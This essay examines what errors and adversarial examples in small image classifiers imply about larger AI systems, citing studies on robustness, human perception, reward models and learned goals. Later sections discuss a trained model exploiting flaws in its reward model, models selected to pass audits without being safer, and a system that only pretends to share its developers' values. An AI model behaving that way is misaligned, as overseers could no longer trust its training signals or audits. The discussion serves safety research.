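Experiments on small classifiers usually have good statistical and internal validity. When an attack lowers accuracy from 95% to nearly zero on thousands of images, chance can't explain the drop. Small networks also take little compute to retrain, so researchers can change one part of the training and keep the rest fixed.

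External validity, meaning whether the results hold for much larger systems, is harder to establish. König and colleagues use the term "proxy model" for a small model trained by the same recipe as a large one, with far less computation. The developers of one 67-billion-parameter language model accurately predicted its performance from proxy models that used a thousandth of the computation. But such predictions often fail when the recipe changes, for example when the mix of training data is different. And if a behaviour appears only above a certain size, experiments below that size can't reveal it. A CIFAR-10 network differs from a frontier model in its data, task and training as well as its size, so it isn't even a proxy model in this sense.

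Comparing published models of different sizes avoids extrapolating from small models to large ones, but any difference in their errors may not be due to size, because the models also differ in their data, design and training.

Construct validity can fail even when researchers test the right model. König and colleagues give an example from privacy research. Researchers measuring how much private data a model leaks often train a finished model on the data several times, instead of including it once in the original training. Repetition makes the model memorise more, so the experiment overstates the leak. Experiments on image classifiers measure wrong labels, and whether a wrong label is the same kind of failure as the one feared in a larger system depends on the concern.

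### How much should a small network's failure count?

Suppose that someone gives even odds to two hypotheses about a certain kind of error: either it persists in very large systems, or it fades as systems grow. Small networks would probably make the error in both cases, say with a probability of 99% if it persists and 95% if it fades. After seeing a small network fail, the probability that the error persists is

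0.5 × 0.99 / (0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 51%.

The observation has changed the estimate by one percentage point. Testing a hundred more networks of the same kind would add little, because similar networks tend to share weaknesses. Once one has failed, both hypotheses predict that nearly all the others will fail too.

A trend across network sizes is more informative than a result at one size. Suppose we start with a 50% probability that an error persists in much larger systems, then measure its rate as networks grow a thousandfold. Suppose also that the chance of the rate staying flat over that range is 70% if the error persists in larger systems and 10% if it fades. By Bayes' rule, a flat rate raises our estimate that the error persists to 88%. A falling rate, which has probabilities of 30% and 90% in the same two cases, lowers it to 25%.

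A flat trend can still mislead if improvement begins only above the tested sizes. Allowing for that might raise the probability of a flat trend under the "fades" hypothesis from 10% to 35%, which would lower the 88% to 67%. All these inputs are invented, but the conclusion depends on how much more likely the observation is under one hypothesis than under the other, not on the exact values.

Errors on shifted images shrink as training images become more varied, but resistance to attack does not reliably improve with size alone. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, proposed measuring how fast robustness improves compared with general ability as models grow. If robustness improves more slowly, the gap between what a system can do and what it can do reliably will widen. Howe and colleagues have since made such measurements for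 language models, though mostly on simple tasks.

### Accidents in unfamiliar conditions

*Humans are very reliable agents* (Vance, 2022) compares the accuracy of the best MNIST networks with the record of human drivers. The United States has roughly one traffic death per 100 million miles driven. If a driver makes 100 decisions per mile, that is one fatal decision in 10 billion. The best MNIST networks get about one digit in 1,000 wrong, an error rate ten million times as high. These figures are deliberately rough, but most corrections to them would still leave a large gap.

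A reader of the essay objected that some of the network's errors may not be real errors. An accuracy of 99.9% on MNIST means ten wrong answers, and Northcutt and colleagues found 15 doubtful labels in the same test set. The best networks may therefore be far more reliable on legible digits than their scores suggest. Vance answered that people design benchmarks for tasks where 99.9% is as good as perfect, and that operating heavy machinery is not such a task. The test set is also far too small to measure very low failure rates. By the rule of three, showing that a system fails at most once in 10 billion decisions would take 30 billion decisions without a failure.

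Another reader suggested letting the network decline to answer. If it could reject the most confusing 0.2% of digits, it might make fewer than one error in a million on the rest. That was a guess, though a plausible one for MNIST. This approach requires the network's confidence to be low whenever its answer is wrong, but small networks can be almost certain that an image of static shows a digit.

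A system that declines to make a decision also needs a safe fallback. Lohn (2020), in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, points out that a driver-assistance system can hand control to the driver when it detects unfamiliar conditions. More automated systems may have nobody to hand control to.

Vance's comparison also matches single labeling errors with catastrophes, but a driver who misjudges a gap can usually still brake. Suppose a driver misjudges one situation in 1,000 and then has two chances to correct the mistake, each of which fails one time in 1,000. If the three failures are independent, one situation in a billion ends badly. A driver only as reliable at each step as an MNIST network would then come within a factor of ten of Vance's figure.

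This is a good objection, but it depends heavily on errors being independent. A network that misclassifies a road in fog will probably misclassify the next camera frame too, because the fog is still there. If each later correction fails half the time, one situation in 4,000 ends badly.

Safety engineers already build reliable systems from less reliable parts. Lohn describes a car industry rule that lets two independent components with medium safety ratings together meet the highest rating. Without such a design, a system that classifies ten images per second and fails whenever it mislabels one would need an accuracy of about 99.999997% to meet even aviation's lowest safety level, which allows one failure per 1,000 hours. The best ImageNet classifiers of 2020 had accuracies in the upper 80s.

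A more optimistic view is that networks mostly extrapolate sensibly to unfamiliar conditions. An accurate network trained on varied data may have only a few plausible ways to handle a new case. A CIFAR-10 network shown a pickup will probably answer "truck" or "automobile", not "frog". Lohn's experiments fit this view, since accuracy fell gradually as images became less like the training data, at a rate sometimes comparable to people's. The close link between accuracy on old and new photographs fits it too.

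A model that behaves sensibly on average can still fail badly in particular settings. Some tumour-detection models did well on slides from familiar hospitals but no better than chance on slides from a new one, and their scores on the familiar slides did not predict this failure.

It is therefore reasonable to expect a large system to make more errors in conditions its training did not cover, though fewer of them if the training was varied. The conclusion that these errors will cause disasters needs a further premise, either that they occur in runs that the usual corrections can't fix or that the system acts before anyone can intervene.

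### Deliberate attack

Deep learning has changed a great deal since the discovery of adversarial examples in 2013. Transformers have replaced many convolutional networks, and many models now train on captioned web images instead of hand-labelled photographs. Models can learn a task from a few examples in their instructions, and many reason at length before they answer. Models are still vulnerable to adversarial examples after all of these changes, and adversarial training is still the main remedy, though only a partial one.

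This record is much stronger evidence than results from any single small network, because it covers different recipes as well as different sizes. It also includes the check at larger scale that König and colleagues require, since attacks now work on GPT-5 and other leading models. Anyone who predicted in 2014, from MNIST alone, that far larger models would be vulnerable has been right so far, and evidence from larger models now supports that prediction.

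Greater ability might eventually remove the weakness. FAR.AI accepts that today's systems may be vulnerable partly because they are less competent than they seem. Its main evidence against relying on greater ability as a fix is KataGo, a Go program that was vulnerable to attack despite its superhuman play. Complete robustness is possible in narrow settings, though. For example, a program that searches every continuation can play noughts and crosses without ever losing.

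In 2023, FAR.AI estimated a 20% chance that researchers would solve the problem before transformative AI (AI that reshapes society) arrived, a 45% chance that they would solve it afterwards, and a 35% chance that they never would. It counted the problem as solved if nobody could practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe, so smaller errors might remain. These estimates are subjective, and FAR.AI itself calls image classification a poor proxy for transformative AI.

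A false description of a picture is harmless until a person or program acts on it. To argue that a vulnerability will lead to harm, one must also assume that an attacker has a motive, can control part of the system's input, and can cause damage through its response. That assumption is reasonable for an assistant that reads web pages and makes purchases, but hard to justify for a program that sorts holiday photographs.

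### Altered images that mislead people

If similar attacks also work on people, the weakness may be a normal property of vision rather than a defect in the networks. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) tested this with pictures altered to fool ten networks at once. The researchers put a layer in front of the networks to blur each picture roughly as the eye does, and changed colour values by up to 32 on a scale of 0 to 255.

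Thirty-eight people saw each picture for about 63 to 71 milliseconds and chose between two classes, such as cat and dog. They made more errors on the altered pictures than on pictures with the same alteration applied upside down, so a loss of picture quality can't fully explain the errors. When neither option was correct, the alteration influenced which one they picked. With unlimited time, people generally still recognised the original object.

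Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, removed the time limit and used smaller changes, of 2 to 16 steps. They showed people two versions of the same picture and asked, for example, which one looked more like a cat. In three experiments with almost 400 people each, participants favoured the version that networks rated as more cat-like. They chose it about 3 to 7 percentage points more often than chance, and they had to choose even if neither version looked like a cat. This is a slight influence on people's choices, much weaker than making them mistake one object for another.

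Adversarially trained networks produced larger effects. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) used such networks to alter animal pictures, keeping each change to an ℓ2 norm of at most 30. People saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose from nine categories.

- About 90% of their answers no longer matched the original animal.
- When the alteration aimed at a particular animal, people chose that animal 60% of the time, against 11% by chance.
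- Alterations of the same size made with a standard network had very little effect on people.

Spread evenly over a picture's 150,528 colour values, an ℓ2 budget of 30 changes each value by about 20 of its 255 steps. The budget is much larger than the usual 0.5 for CIFAR-10 partly because these pictures have many more values. People needed roughly twice as large a change as the adversarially trained networks did for the same effect. Whether these answers were errors is also debatable, because if nine people in ten see a different animal, the picture may have become a picture of something else.

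Not every study finds such agreement between people and networks. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020) examined adversarial images for which people had seemed to guess the networks' labels. The agreement was weak and seemed to come from superficial clues, such as colour, combined with the short list of possible answers. After the researchers controlled for the choice of images and answers, agreement dropped to near chance.

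These studies show that people can also be misled, but much less easily than standard networks. Even if people were equally vulnerable, attacks on networks would still be a concern, because an attacker can copy an open network, refine an attack in private and reuse it on every system that runs the same network. Nobody can compute a gradient through a person's brain, and no two people are exact copies. Human vulnerability also makes human supervision a weaker safeguard.

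### A system that exploits its judge

Developers often train a large model using another model that scores its answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict which ones they prefer. Developers then train the main model to get high scores from the reward model. FAR.AI argues that adversarial weaknesses are most worrying in such helper models, because training rewards the main model for finding them.

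Training a model against a reward model closely resembles an image attack. An attacker changes pixels in the direction that raises a classifier's score for the wrong class, while training changes the main model's parameters so that its answers score higher with the reward model. Both procedures search for inputs that a trained network overrates. Construct validity is therefore better for this concern than for the other concerns about AI systems' own behaviour, even though one network labels thumbnails and the other rates text.

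One difference is that the main model's answers don't have to stay within a small distance of a genuine one. The closest result from small networks is therefore the search by Nguyen and colleagues, which had no such limit and found static that networks classified as digits. According to FAR.AI, language models have the same problem: reward models still give some gibberish high scores, so developers add a penalty that keeps the main model close to its earlier behaviour. This penalty works somewhat like a perturbation budget.

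FAR.AI rates how much risk of exploitation different training and checking methods carry. The ratings are subjective.

| Method | Main system's ability to exploit the helper | Incentive to do so | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on a learned reward model | Medium | High | High |
| AI systems that help people judge work too hard to check alone | Medium | High | High |
| Imitating human demonstrations | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
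| A model that imitates people, consults copies of itself and learns from the results | High | Low | Medium |
| Tools for auditing a model | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

The incentive is weaker for auditing tools because their results don't directly change the model. But if developers adjust the training and try again each time a model fails an audit, they may end up selecting a model that passes without being any safer.

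Searching for high-scoring answers can turn a rare flaw into a common one. Suppose one in 10,000 answers is a bad one that a reward model scores above every good answer. If the main model picks the highest-scoring of ten random answers, it picks a bad one about 0.1% of the time. If it picks from 100,000, it almost certainly picks a bad one. The reward model's accuracy on random answers is 99.99% in both cases. Training has a similar effect because it makes high-scoring answers more likely, though it doesn't literally draw answers at random and keep the best.

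The main reply is that training tolerates a surprising number of wrong labels. *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (Rolnick, Veit and colleagues, 2017) reports that a convolutional network reached 91% accuracy on clean MNIST test digits after training with 100 randomly labelled images for every correctly labelled one. With ten random labels per correct one, a ResNet reached 85% on CIFAR-10. Occasional mistakes by human raters might therefore also do little damage.

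Training still works despite this noise because random errors are spread evenly across the classes. Suppose a digit has one correct label and 100 random ones. About ten of the random labels will be correct by chance, so the correct class gets about 11 labels and each wrong class gets about ten. With enough data, training can pick up this small difference. Rolnick and colleagues found that 90% accuracy required about 2,000 correct labels when there were ten random labels per correct one, and 10,000 when there were 50. Errors biased towards particular classes did little extra harm until the most common wrong label was about as frequent as the correct one.

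The result from Rolnick and colleagues is a good answer to the fear that any error in human feedback ruins a system, but it doesn't address exploitation, because they explicitly assume that the errors don't come from an adversary. If raters consistently prefer confident answers to correct ones, collecting more ratings will teach the reward model the same preference more precisely. Training the main model to maximize that reward will then push it toward the cases where confidence and correctness differ. An accuracy of 91% is also far below what a system that makes millions of consequential decisions would need.

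Developers can update the judge while the main model trains, by having people label new exploits and training the reward model to score them low. Whether this works depends on whether the judge can be updated as fast as the main model finds new exploits, and the evidence from Go is discouraging. FAR.AI reports that an attacker starting from random play won decisively against KataGo after 0.3% as much training as KataGo had received, or 6% against a version trained to resist such attacks. Correction also fails if an exploit fools the people labeling it. Tools that inspect a model's parameters may be safer, because a model has no direct control over its own parameters.

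The errors in small classifiers therefore make it reasonable to expect that a learned judge has flaws that ordinary tests miss. The concern is justified only if the main system's training also searches hard enough to reach those flaws before anyone notices and repairs them.

### A system that has learned the wrong goal

Some researchers see image classification as a small version of the problem of giving AI systems human values. People can recognise a cat, or decent behaviour, without being able to write down the rule they use, so developers have to teach both through examples and then test the result on more examples. Image classifiers trained this way agree closely with people on ordinary pictures, but they also make errors that random tests almost never find and a deliberate search finds quickly. A system that learned human values this way might have similar failures.

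The experiment with joined pictures of digits and photographs showed that good performance on a test doesn't reveal which rule a network has learned. The same is true of a system of any size, as long as the examples fit more than one rule. But it doesn't follow that a large system will learn a harmful rule, or that it will learn an unintended one as often as a small network does. ViT-22B, for example, relied on shape much more than smaller networks did, which made it more like people in this respect.

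In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) doubts that small differences between an AI system's values and human values would be disastrous. People's values already differ from one another, so a system's values could fall within the human range or close to it. She also expects the difference to shrink with more training data. She gives the example of drawing faces, where a child working from memory may leave out the nose, but an image generator trained on photographs almost never does. Grace makes an exception for a system that understands its situation and only pretends to share its developers' values, since its real values could be almost anything.

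The comparison with faces is a fair reply to the claim that learned concepts always leave out something essential. But generating typical faces is different from searching for the image that a face detector scores highest. That search may well produce something without a nose, even if the detector is almost always right about photographs. Similarly, a learned set of values could be close to ours on ordinary choices and still give its highest score to something terrible.

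Much therefore depends on how hard a system pushes towards the highest score. Grace argues that many useful systems would not push very hard. A program can tidy a house or help run a business by behaving in familiar ways, without searching for every possible way to reach its goal. Customers may also prefer such programs, for the same reason employers often prefer staff who follow the rules. Image classifiers offer no evidence on this point, because they don't choose actions.

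The results of Gaziv and colleagues suggest that adversarial training also brings a network's concepts somewhat closer to people's. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, found clear limits. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, each designed so that two adversarially trained ImageNet networks would confidently give it different labels. Sixty people then chose between the two labels.

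The four networks matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, while the majority view of other people matched those choices 85 to 87% of the time. The networks' average had to be near 50%, because only one of two disagreeing networks can match a given answer. The more informative result is that none of the four did noticeably better than the others. Seventeen other robust networks, which played no part in making the pictures, provide a fairer comparison. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The pictures were designed to be unusual, so these figures don't show how much disagreement to expect on ordinary photographs.

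Errors in image classifiers show that a larger system could have a dangerous goal only if we also assume that the system pursues goals, that its training leaves room for a harmful one, and that it pursues that goal hard enough for the difference from the intended goal to matter. Small classifiers provide evidence only about whether training leaves room for unintended rules. KataGo does pursue a goal, but it is the one its developers intended, which is to win, and it loses because it misjudges the position.
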